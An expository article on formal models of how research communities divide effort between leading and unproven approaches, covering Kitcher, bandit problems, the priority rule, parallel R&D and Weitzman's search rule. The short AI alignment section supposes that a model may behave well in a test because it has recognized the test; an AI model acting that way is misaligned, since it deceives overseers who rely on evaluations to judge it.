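# Formal models of exploration and exploitation in the division of scientific labor

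## The problem of dividing researchers among approaches

The division of scientific labor is the way a research community divides its members among rival approaches to a problem. Philosophers of science, economists and organizational researchers have built mathematical models of it. Most of these models address how many people should work on the approach that looks best and how many should try something else.

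*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) describes a research approach as including the questions a group asks, its instruments and methods, and the background theories it relies on. The leading plan is the approach that looks best on present evidence, and an unproven direction is one with less evidence behind it or a lower estimated chance of success. Exploitation means putting effort into the leading plan. Exploration means putting effort into approaches whose worth is less well known, partly to learn what they are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) gives the example of a scientist seeking a better treatment for a disease, who can build on the dominant hypothesis about its cause or pursue new ideas in the hope of a breakthrough.

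### One researcher and the whole community

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, introduced the problem with a fable about chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favored the phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned it for Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Kitcher supposes that at noon on April 23, 1787, an experiment by Lavoisier lowered the support for phlogiston from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston that morning and, once the news has traveled, they all work on its rival. None of them has reasoned badly, but a monarch with the power to assign chemists to theories would hardly have assigned them all to one when the two had nearly equal support.

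One reply is that chemists can work on a theory without believing it, so all of them could believe the better-supported theory while some work on the other. Kitcher doubts that this solves the puzzle. Someone who wants true beliefs for herself seems to have every reason to work on the theory that is more likely to be true. It makes sense for her to volunteer for the theory she considers less likely only if she sees herself as one member of a group with a common aim.

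Suppose the leading approach has a 50% chance of success with one researcher and 55% with two, while an unproven approach has a 20% chance with one. Two researchers deciding alone each pick the leading approach. But if they split up, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%. The community optimum is the distribution of researchers that gives the community its best chance of success, which here is one person on each approach. This definition assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success. Kitcher allows that they may not, in which case each goal has its own optimum, but he sets this complication aside to ask whether scientists competing for credit would distribute themselves well.

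Kitcher also gives two historical cases. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston into the 1790s, probably for longer than was reasonable. Alexander du Toit kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, when geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks both scientific communities were better off for having these holdouts. Du Toit is the more appealing example because drift turned out to be right, but this also makes him weaker evidence, since it is easy to pick out a stubborn minority after it has won. Phlogiston turned out to be wrong, so the case for Priestley has to be that one last check on it was worth a few chemists' time. That is plausible, but it depends on how much work the check took and how likely it was to vindicate phlogiston, which nobody has estimated.

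### The bandit problem

The chemists have a reason to diversify because there are many of them. A single person with time to try several approaches has a different reason, which is to learn how well each one works. The bandit problem models this reason alone. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payoffs, and can learn what a machine pays only by playing it.

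A simple example has two options and two tries. The known option succeeds half the time. The unknown option has a fixed chance of success, θ, which at the start is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Its average is also one half, so the two options are equally good for a single try.

With two tries there is. Say the first try goes to the unknown option and succeeds. Options with a high θ produce successes more often, so Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the weight on each value of θ by θ itself. The weights must still add up to one, which makes the new density 2θ, and the new average is

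∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3.

After a failure, the density is 2(1 − θ) and the average falls to 1/3. *Multi-arm bandits* (Goldberg, 2017) derives the general formula for the average, which is (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n tries.

The best second move follows directly. After a success, stay with the unknown option, which now has a 2/3 chance. After a failure, go back to the known one, which still has its 1/2. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected number of successes is

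1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 13/12, or about 1.083.

Using the known option twice gives 1.0. Using the known option first and the unknown one second also gives 1.0, because no try remains in which to use what the researcher learned about the unknown option.

Suppose the known option has a success rate of p. Trying the unknown option first yields 1/2 + 1/3 + p/2 expected successes, and using the known option twice yields 2p. The two are equal at p = 5/9, so trying the unknown option first is better whenever the known option's success rate is below about 55.6%, even though the unknown option's estimated chance of success is only 50%.

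That limit rises with the number of tries remaining, because a good discovery can be used on every later try, while a disappointing first try wastes only that one. Extending the same calculation gives these figures. The middle columns show expected successes when the known option works half the time, and the third column assumes the best possible choices after the first try.

| Tries left | Known option every time | Unknown option first | Success rate of the known option at which exploring stops paying |
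|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.083 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 1.500 | 1.667 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.258 | 61.6% |

The limit approaches 100% as the number of tries increases. It is lower if later successes count for less. When the second success is worth half as much as the first, for example, the two-try limit drops from 55.6% to 53.3%.

Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, proved for a broad family of bandit problems that when two options have the same expected immediate payoff, the one with less information behind it is more desirable. If the untested option in the two-try example instead had nine successes and nine failures on record, its estimated chance of success would still be one half, but another success would raise the estimate only to 52.4%. Starting with it would yield 1.012 expected successes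 instead of 1.083, because there would be little left to learn about it.

An unproven direction can be worth trying even when it looks worse than the leading plan. Goldberg imagines a doctoral student whose steady project yields an average of one new result a day. A new problem has a 1/2 probability of yielding one result every day, a 1/4 probability of yielding five results on a third of days and nothing on the others, and a 1/4 probability of being hopeless. It therefore yields 11/12 of a result a day on average, slightly less than the steady project. If only two days remain, the student should ignore it. If three remain, the new problem is worth a day's work, because there is a 1-in-12 chance that the first day yields five results, leaving two more days to work on what is now known to be the better problem. Trying it raises the expected total from 3 results to 3.03.

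So far, the person who accepts the lower chance of success from exploring also gets the benefit. The community's problem returns when two people divide the two tries. Suppose the known option succeeds 55% of the time, and Anna makes the first try and Ben, who sees her result, makes the second. If Anna explores, her chance of success falls from 55% to 50%, while Ben's rises from 55% to 60.8%. Together they gain slightly, but Anna loses, so she will stay with the known option unless she cares about Ben's results or someone compensates her.

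Research differs from playing slot machines in several ways. A slot machine pays out immediately and visibly, but an approach may take years to produce anything, and people may disagree over whether a result counts as a success. Working on an approach can also improve it, whereas playing a slot machine doesn't change it.

### Coordination and cognitive diversity

Writers on this subject use "division of labor" for two things that are easily confused. Coordination is the spread of people over different approaches. Cognitive diversity is a difference in the rules people use to choose an approach. For example, one researcher copies whatever has worked for others, while another avoids anything others have tried. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, makes much the same distinction, calling the spread of people "division of cognitive labor", and studies how differences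 in rules can produce it.

A community can have diversity in the approaches its members pursue without diversity in how they choose them, and vice versa. Ten identical researchers who draw lots for ten approaches will each work on a different one, though they all follow the same rule. A cautious researcher and a risk-seeking one may both choose the leading approach, the first because it is safe and the second because it has the largest potential reward. Evidence that a community gains when its members work on different approaches is therefore not an argument for recruiting people with different temperaments.

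Alexander and colleagues dispute an earlier claim that mixing search rules greatly increases a community's output, though they regard some gains from dividing the work as obvious: it avoids needless repetition, makes use of unequal talents, and makes large projects manageable. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, defends the mixture with a model in which some scientists follow others, some explore, and the community benefits from having both, subject to one restriction. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013) goes further and attributes many of the benefits of divided labor to differences among the people who do it. Much of the disagreement is about simulations of an epistemic landscape, a map on which each point represents an approach and its height represents the value of what scientists would find by using it.

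An author's choice of words does not show which of the two they mean. Kitcher writes of "cognitive diversity", but *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) interprets the phrase as a variety of theories or methods directed at a common problem, which makes it a matter of coordination.

### Agent-based simulations

Many of the models are agent-based simulations, computer programs that represent each researcher as an agent with beliefs and a rule for acting on them. In each round, every agent chooses an approach, receives a result that depends partly on chance, and revises its beliefs. In some models, agents also learn from each other's results. The modeler runs the program thousands of times and counts how often the community reaches the desired outcome.

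In a simple simulation of the bandit example, one researcher always works on the option with the higher estimated success rate, and stays with the unknown option when the estimates are tied. The known option succeeds 50% of the time and the unknown one 60%, though the researcher has no way of knowing the second figure. Once the unknown option has produced more failures than successes, its estimate falls below one half and the researcher drops it. The switch is permanent, because working on the known option provides no information about the other. Always choosing the option that looks better therefore leads the researcher to abandon the better option two times out of three in the long run (0.4 divided by 0.6, by a standard result on random walks).

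That case can be solved without a computer. But when ten researchers start from different beliefs and see only some of one another's results, the algebra soon becomes too complicated, and simulation is the practical way to find out what happens.

Philosophers disagree about what such a program can establish. It can at least show that something is possible, for instance that a community of reasonable individuals can settle on the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes results like this as proofs of concept or "how-possibly" explanations, and many philosophers hold that explaining real episodes or recommending policy requires more. First, the program must do what its designer says it does. Alexander and colleagues found coding errors in one of the most influential simulations in the field. The assumptions must also bear some resemblance to real scientists, and most of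 the models are weak in this respect because their designers deliberately kept them simple enough to understand how they work. Without direct evidence, a modeler can at least check whether the result holds with other parameter values, other assumptions, or a different kind of model. A result that does is less likely to be an accident of the program, though it could still be false of real laboratories.

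### AI alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people who check them. Researchers disagree about how to do this. Some train models on human judgments of their answers, some try to read a model's aims from its internal workings, some design monitoring and restrictions that should hold even if those aims are bad, and others look for a mathematical theory of what a safe system would be. The field therefore faces a choice between a leading plan and unproven directions, with two difficulties that the slot machine problem lacks. First, feedback is weak, because a model that behaves well in a test may have sound aims or may have recognized the test, and some failures may appear only in systems that nobody has built yet. Second, dangerous systems may arrive before reliable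 methods do, and such a deadline would reduce the number of later attempts that could benefit from exploring.

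## Credit for being first and the spread of scientists across approaches

Real science has no monarch who can order some chemists to work on the less likely theory, so Kitcher asks whether ambition could lead some of them to do so. In his second example, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which they all think is more likely to work, or they can guess at the structure and build models out of toy parts. In one country, the chemists care only about finding the answer, so they all use crystallography, and they have not yet found the structure. Chemists in a neighboring country want the prize that comes with the answer, and some of them build models.

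### The best division of twelve chemists

Kitcher gives each method a success function, which relates the method's chance of success to the number of people working on it. The chance is zero when nobody works on the method, rises with each person added, and levels off at a ceiling that reflects how promising the method is. One of the functions he uses is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of people, p is the ceiling, and k sets how quickly the chance rises as people are added.

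Suppose there are twelve chemists. Crystallography has a ceiling of 0.6 and model building a ceiling of 0.3, and each recruit closes 30% of the gap between a method's present chance and its ceiling. If n of the twelve use crystallography, the success functions are

crystallography: 0.6(1 − 0.7^n)

model building: 0.3(1 − 0.7^(12 − n)).

To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two.

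With all twelve on crystallography, that chance is 0.592. The twelfth crystallographer adds less than 0.004 to it, while a first model builder would add 0.09. A planner should therefore keep moving people until one more person would add the same amount to either method. This is the rule of equal marginal returns. Treating n as a continuous quantity and writing k for −ln 0.7, or about 0.357, the two slopes are equal when

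0.6k × 0.7^n = 0.3k × 0.7^(12 − n).

Dividing by 0.3k and taking logarithms gives ln 2 − kn = −k(12 − n), so n = 6 + ln 2/(2k), or 6.97. In whole numbers, the best division is seven crystallographers and five model builders, with a 0.800 chance of success. The seventh crystallographer adds 0.0212 to that chance but would add only 0.0151 as a sixth model builder, and the fifth model builder adds 0.0216 but would add only 0.0148 as an eighth crystallographer.

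A very small community should not divide its labor. The second of two chemists adds 0.126 to the chance of success by working on crystallography, but would add only 0.090 by building models. A third chemist should build models, because that adds 0.090, while a third crystallographer would add 0.088.

### Truth-seekers and prize-seekers

Chemists never reach this division if each wants to be using the method that finds the answer. If they ignore one another, they compare a lone crystallographer's 0.18 chance of success with a lone model builder's 0.09. If they know which method everyone else has chosen, the twelfth chemist compares 0.592 for crystallography with 0.09 for model building, which favors crystallography even more. Kitcher thinks that defining a rational person as one who joins whichever method most improves the community's chance avoids the question, because it builds altruism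 into the definition of rationality.

The prize-seekers each want to win the prize themselves. Kitcher supposes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance of winning is her method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes how such a person is pulled both toward the project most likely to succeed and toward the one with fewer competitors.

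| Crystallographers | Model builders | Community's chance | Share per crystallographer | Share per model builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.592 | 0.049 | – |
| 11 | 1 | 0.678 | 0.053 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.736 | 0.058 | 0.077 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.773 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.793 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.800 | 0.079 | 0.050 |

If all twelve scientists start as crystallographers, one who switches to model building raises her share from 0.049 to 0.090. Others keep switching until there are nine crystallographers and three model builders. At that point, a crystallographer has 0.064 and would get 0.057 as the fourth model builder, while a model builder has 0.066 and would get 0.058 as the tenth crystallographer. Nobody gains by switching, and the community's chance of success is 0.773. Self-interest has therefore recovered most of what the community loses when high-minded scientists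 all choose crystallography.

Credit for being first does not fully achieve the best division, because each scientist's expected share is an average, while the optimum depends on what the last person adds. The ninth crystallographer collects an expected 0.064 but adds only 0.010 to the chance of success. The rest comes out of her colleagues' shares. Kitcher shows that when both methods are close to their ceilings, prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to those ceilings, which here would mean eight crystallographers and four model builders. But with only three or four model builders, that method is still well short of its ceiling, so the split is nine and three. Sixty chemists do divide in proportion, with forty crystallographers and twenty model builders, although the optimum is thirty-one and twenty-nine. This lowers the chance of success by only about two in ten thousand, because both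 methods already have about as many people as they can use.

The prize can also fail to divide the community at all. Kitcher's other success function is S-shaped, so the first few people achieve little and progress speeds up once there is a critical mass. If the ceilings stay the same and each method needs four people to reach its ceiling, his formula gives a lone model builder a 0.047 chance of success and a pair 0.15. With all twelve on crystallography, each has a share of 0.05, so nobody leaves alone, and the community's chance of success stays at 0.6 when it could be 0.9. But two who leave together get 0.075 each, and others then follow until eight work on crystallography and four on model building, which is optimal. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who has the authority to take her students with her when she switches methods.

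Kitcher treats theories separately from methods, because people can develop a theory successfully for years and it can still be false. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of two rival theories, which add up to one. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides and one theory overcomes its difficulties while the other fails to, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. If the dispute stays open, it gains nothing. With enough people on each side, and a chance p that a true theory overcomes its difficulties, dividing is better when

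p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

For the chemists of 1787, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for the two theories, the right side of the inequality is 0.02u₁. If settling the dispute is worth half as much as u₁ (u₂ = 0.5u₁), they should divide whenever p is above 4%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that united work on a false theory is as large a loss as united work on a true one is a gain. If united work on a false theory had zero value instead, the right side would be 0.51u₁, and dividing could never be worthwhile at that value of u₂.

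### Strevens's case for the priority rule

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, studies the priority rule, the custom of giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote his two-part statement of the rule. It rewards achievement and ignores effort and talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement. A team that finishes a week late therefore gets no credit, even for years of good work. Strevens defends the rule on the grounds that society usually gets little from a second discovery of the same thing, so the rule rewards scientists for what society receives. He regards this as fair as well as efficient.

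He compares the priority rule with less extreme schemes. One, which he calls Marge, pays each scientist according to how much she adds to her own project's chance of success (Muldoon and Weisberg 2011, *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*). Marge divides the twelve chemists into exactly seven and five, because scientists who want the largest payment under this scheme follow the rule of equal marginal returns. It is hard to see how the priority rule could improve on this division.

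The priority rule improves on Marge only when both methods can succeed. Suppose they succeed or fail independently, and a second success is worthless. The optimum is now eight crystallographers and four model builders, with a 0.664 chance that at least one method works. Marge still produces seven and five, because it gives model builders full credit for successes that may only repeat what the crystallographers have found. The priority rule discounts those successes. Suppose the crystallographers finish first in three-quarters of the cases in which both methods work, and each chemist's reward is what she adds to her own side's chance of finishing first. The chemists then settle at eight and four. Muldoon and Weisberg similarly describe Strevens's own comparison as showing that priority draws more people than Marge to the project with the higher potential, and so comes closer to the optimum.

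But the advantage depends on how the winning side shares the credit. If its members share it equally, the same twelve chemists end up divided eleven to one, with a 0.625 chance of success, lower than the 0.663 under Marge. How colleagues share the credit can therefore matter more than whether the runner-up gets any. Rubin and Schneider quote Strevens's assumption that a program's workers divide its prestige according to their contributions, which for twelve interchangeable chemists could easily mean equal shares.

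Unequal prizes could correct the crowding. Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a community can become more productive when some questions carry more credit than they seem to deserve, or when some researchers receive more than their share. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarizes their main finding as the need to over-reward key challenges so that self-interested researchers will solve them. In the earlier case where at most one method can succeed and its users share the prize equally, suppose a structure found by model building earns one and a half times the usual prize. The chemists then settle at seven and five instead of nine and three. Somebody has to set that premium, which fits Viola's argument in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) that a good division depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand.

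### What scientists know

To compare 0.064 with 0.057, a chemist needs to know both success functions and which approach each of her colleagues is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that scientists know either. They rebuilt the model as a simulation of 500 scientists rewarded under the Marge scheme, reproduced the original pattern, and then dropped the assumption that scientists have this knowledge.

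They first varied how much each scientist knew about who was working on what. The simulated scientists were placed at random on a map of 35 by 35 units with its opposite edges joined. Distance on the map represented lack of communication, and each scientist saw only the colleagues within a certain radius. Two projects offered the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needed more people to reach that maximum. Scientists who could see everyone mostly chose the harder project, because the easier one soon had enough people. Most chose the easier project when the radius was 12 units or less, and nobody worked on the harder one when it was below 7.

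In the example of the twelve chemists, a chemist under Marge should build models only if she sees at least two more colleagues using crystallography than building models. A chemist who can see only one colleague never sees a gap that large. If all twelve are in her position, they all choose crystallography, and the community is back at 0.592 even though each chemist is trying to contribute as much as she can.

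Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the colleagues a scientist sees are a biased sample of the field, because scientists mostly talk to people who work on similar things. Even with a perfect sample, she would need to know the size of the community, because the best division between approaches depends on it. For example, the best split is 58% to 42% for twelve chemists and 52% to 48% for sixty.

Muldoon and Weisberg then let the scientists see everyone but disagree about the success functions. They argue that such disagreement is to be expected because the probability in a success function can only be someone's estimate. Phlogiston chemistry, for example, had no chance of explaining chemical reactions, so a figure of 30% could only have been a scientist's guess. In the simulation, each scientist had her own estimate of how easy each project was, and the estimates were right on average. As the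 spread of estimates grew, the share of scientists on the wrong project rose from 1% to 2.5% and then 7%, with too many on the easier project. A larger difference in difficulty raised the last figure to nearly 12%. In a community of 50, about 17% too many worked on the harder project instead. When scientists could see only those within a certain radius and also disagreed about the success functions, the results were worse at moderate radii, but at small radii the two errors partly canceled.

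Of the two objections, seeing too few colleagues is the more serious because it can leave an approach with nobody on it. These percentages measure how many scientists are misplaced, and misplacing them may do very little harm. By the simulation's formula, moving 35 of the 500 scientists from the harder project to the easier one lowers the projects' combined chances by less than 0.2% of one project's maximum. Disagreement also eases the original problem, since chemists who disagree about which method is better won't all choose the same one, whether or not there is a prize.

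Kitcher anticipated the objection that scientists don't know the exact probabilities. He replied that these idealize the rough sense scientists do have that too many or too few people are using a method. The table gives his reply some support. The first chemist to leave crystallography nearly doubles her expected share, an opportunity large enough to notice without precise figures. The first two departures raise the community's chance of success from 0.592 to 0.736, about 70% of the possible improvement. Rough judgment would therefore achieve much of the improvement, provided that chemists can tell when almost no one is using an approach.

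What scientists know about their competitors' work depends partly on what those competitors disclose, and competing for credit gives them a reason to keep quiet. Strevens argued that scientists would agree to a contract requiring everyone to share their results, but that a scientist who wants only credit does better by breaking it. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) uses a game-theoretic model to prove that sharing can be in such a scientist's interest even without a contract. Sharing helps competitors see what others have done, but scientists who publish their results may still not announce what they plan to work on next.

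Both models also start with the rival approaches already in existence. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that somebody has to invent them, using time that could have gone into developing the old ones. In its simulation, the attraction of a theory is (A + 1)^α/(P + 1), where A is the number of people working on it, P is the number of contributions it has already received, and α measures how much people gain from working on the same thing. A new theory has no workers and no contributions, so its attraction is 1. If twelve scientists have all spent t rounds on one theory, its attraction is 13^α/(12t + 1), which falls to the level of a new theory after fourteen rounds if α is 2 and after one round if α is 1. The scientists choose theories with probabilities proportional to these attractions, which produces a cycle of exploiting a theory until its easy rewards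 are used up and then moving on to new ones. Neither Kitcher's prize nor the priority rule produces such a cycle by itself, because in those models nobody can start a third approach.

### Who gets the credit

In Strevens's model, whoever finishes first automatically receives the credit. Rubin and Schneider object that credit comes from individual scientists, not a central authority. Scientists credit whoever they have heard of, and prestige follows once enough of them name the same person. For example, in 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists were ready to hear about it, and he got the credit.

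Rubin and Schneider simulated networks of 100 scientists in which newcomers prefer to form links with people who already have many. Two scientists make the same discovery at the same time, and everyone else credits the one whose news reaches them first. A discoverer wins the prestige if two-thirds of the community credits them. Scientists who joined earlier win more often because they have more links. When one social group had entered the field before another equally able group, its members won 42.3% of the contests between the groups, lost 16.7% and tied the rest. The later group's disadvantage could last indefinitely if it stayed a minority and people strongly preferred links within their own group.

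Scientists who expect this may choose an approach partly based on whether people like them get credit there. Rubin and Schneider started a community at its optimum of 70 people on one program and 30 on the other, and it soon drifted away. Their model supports the claim that credit is unfair much more strongly than the claim that it wastes labor. With their success functions, n/(n + 10) and m/(m + 50), the chance that at least one program succeeds falls only from 92.2% at the optimum to 91.7% when the community divides evenly.

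### Haste

The priority rule also affects how carefully scientists work once they have chosen a project. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, a scientist decides how long to let a project mature, weighing better work against the risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them most and do them worst.

Suppose a result would earn 60 units of credit today and 100 after another year of checking, and each rival has a 20% chance of publishing it within that year. With one rival, waiting yields an expected 80 units, so the scientist waits. With three, her chance of being first falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so waiting yields only about 51 units and she publishes now. If the runner-up received half the credit, waiting would yield about 76 units even with three rivals, and she would finish checking. How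 much competition discourages checking therefore depends on how much credit a scientist loses by coming second.

Hurried first results challenge Strevens's main premise that later successes add little. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that Strevens's defense of the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the evidence on replication gives reason to doubt them. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, and a test gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. One positive result raises the probability to 77%, and a second, independent one raises it to 96%. The second team removes most of the remaining doubt but gets no credit under the priority rule.

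## Economic models of parallel research and development

Kitcher's chemists choose their own methods, but a government buying a new aircraft can pay several teams to try different designs and then keep the best. Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, modeled this strategy in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development* (1961).

### Paying for several designs and keeping one

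Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's example. The Air Force wants a new fighter and does not know which design is best. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design then needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. After the tests, the Air Force drops every design but one, so it pays for final development only once.

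A second prototype lowers the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. This saves an expected 0.24 × $50 million, or $12 million, which is more than the prototype costs. A third saves only $7.2 million. But a good design also saves 30 months. If the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, a good design is worth $80 million more than a poor one, and the third prototype is worth an expected $11.5 million. A fourth would be worth only $6.9 million, so the Air Force should stop at three.

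| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to 3, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Nelson had compared only prototypes built at the same time, so Scherer added the last row, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and builds another only if the first is poor. This plan is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest. It beats the parallel plans if a month's delay costs the Air Force less than about half a million dollars.

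Combining parallel and sequential trials can do better than using either approach alone. Scherer also considered trials that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, where a success is worth $25,000 a year. If all of them must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. With two yearly rounds, it is worth planning for up to 174 trials and an 83% chance, because the second round goes ahead only if the first one fails. Adding a second round raised profits substantially, but a third and fourth added little.

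*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) describes parallel work as most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The last condition matters because the method relies on dropping weaker designs before they become expensive.

### The best of several paths

In Nelson's model, designs are either good or poor. Suppose instead that the value of each path follows a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and that only the best path counts. The better of two values equals their average plus half the gap between them. For two independent paths, the gap averages 2/√π standard deviations, so the better path exceeds the mean by an average of 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations. The figures for more than two paths come from numerical integration.

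| Paths | Gain over one path, independent | Added by the last path | Gain over one path, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

A funder should add paths until the next one would add less value than it costs. If each path costs the equivalent of 0.12 standard deviations of value, the funder should stop at five, because a sixth would add only 0.10.

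The last column shows the effect of paths tending to succeed or fail together, for instance because they all rely on the same assumption. If every pair of paths has a correlation of ρ, each path's value is the sum of a shared part, √ρ × C, and its own part, √(1 − ρ) × Z, where C and the Z's are independent and have a standard deviation of one. The shared part is the same whichever path is chosen, so the gain from choosing the best path shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times its independent value. With a correlation of 0.75, the gain is halved. Ten such paths gain less than three independent ones, and at the same cost per path the funder should now stop at three.

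This gives an unproven direction a value that its own average does not reflect. A funder that already supports the leading plan might add either a variant of it, with the same average and a correlation of 0.75, or an independent direction that has a lower average but varies as much. The variant adds 0.28 standard deviations, and the independent direction adds the same amount when its average is 0.7 standard deviations lower.

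These figures assume that the funder can tell which path turned out best. If the funder has only a test score, the gain is multiplied by the correlation between the score and the true value, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. For many inventions, the normal distribution understates the gain because it makes very large successes too rare. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations account for 48% to 93% of all profits, depending on the sample, and concludes that more lopsided payoffs justify more paths. Scherer also warns that one organization's trials may be correlated because the organization may favor certain broad approaches.

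### The order in which to try uncertain options

When projects must be done in sequence, the funder must decide which to start first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a company that can develop two technologies for making the same product but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period.

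Alpha looks better in every respect. It is worth 55.5 if the company develops nothing else, while omega is worth 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first. Starting with omega and turning to alpha if it fails is worth

−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.5)/1.1² = 56.3,

while starting with alpha, and then trying omega only if alpha saves 55, is worth 55.9.

Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation price. This is the size of a guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to try the option, with the guaranteed reward still available afterwards. For omega, the price z solves

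z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × z)/1.1²,

which gives 58.0. Alpha's price is 55.8. The searcher tries the option with the highest price first, then the next highest, and stops on finding a reward above the price of every option left.

An option's price depends only on its cost, its delay, and its good outcomes. If alpha's worse outcome were 0 instead of 55, its price would still be 55.8, because a searcher who gets a bad result can move on to something else. Spreading an option's rewards more widely around the same average can therefore move it up the search order. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains the advantage of riskier options in terms of information. In its example, a searcher who opens the safer box first will open the riskier one next whatever she finds, so the first result does not help her decide what to do.

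Omega comes first because its success is worth 240, more than alpha can ever save. But if every approach would solve the same problem equally well, and delay doesn't matter, Weitzman's rule reduces to trying first the one with the highest chance of success per dollar. An unproven direction with a 20% chance then comes before a leading plan with a 50% chance only if it costs less than two-fifths as much to test.

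The rule also assumes that there is enough time to try every option. If the company could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, and Weitzman expects a binding deadline to favor less risky options. The rule further assumes that the options are independent. When one trial carries information about others, Weitzman thinks it plausible that a searcher should try highly correlated options earlier, because each result is more informative. So correlation, which makes parallel paths less valuable, may make a path a better place to start a sequential search. Finally, the rule assumes that the searcher must develop a technology before using it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, lets her take an untested option and finds that both the best order and the best stopping point can change.

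### Whether competition produces the right mix

A funder who pays for all the work can follow these rules, but competing firms and laboratories each choose a project they hope will win, as scientists do under the priority rule. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) studied a case where two rivals compete, only the best result has value, and the winner collects all of it.

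They found that rivals choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two teams can both follow the leading plan, which has a 50% chance of working and works for both or for neither. A team that succeeds alone wins a prize of 1, and if both succeed they split it, so each expects 0.25. If one team moved to an independent, unproven direction with a 30% chance of success, it would win the whole prize 15% of the time and half of it another 15% of the time. Its expected prize would fall to 0.225, so it stays with the leading plan. But the move would raise the chance that at least one team succeeds from 50% to 65%. The benefit would go to the other team, whose expected prize would rise from 0.25 to 0.425.

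Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competition can make projects too risky. In their illustration, a firm's result is equally likely to be any value between 4 and 5, and its rival can choose the same range or the range from 3 to 6, which has the same average. If the winner receives the value of its result, the wider range raises the rival's expected reward by 0.28 but the expected value of the best result by only 0.22. The firm with the narrow range loses the difference, because a result near 5 no longer guarantees that it wins. If the wider range costs an extra 0.25, the rival will choose it even though society would be better off if it didn't. The finding holds only if very good outcomes are not too rare.

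These findings are compatible, since similarity is about whether projects fail together and risk is about how much each project's outcome varies. Competing teams may therefore choose projects that are too risky and also nearly alike, which undermines the simple view that competition makes researchers cautious.

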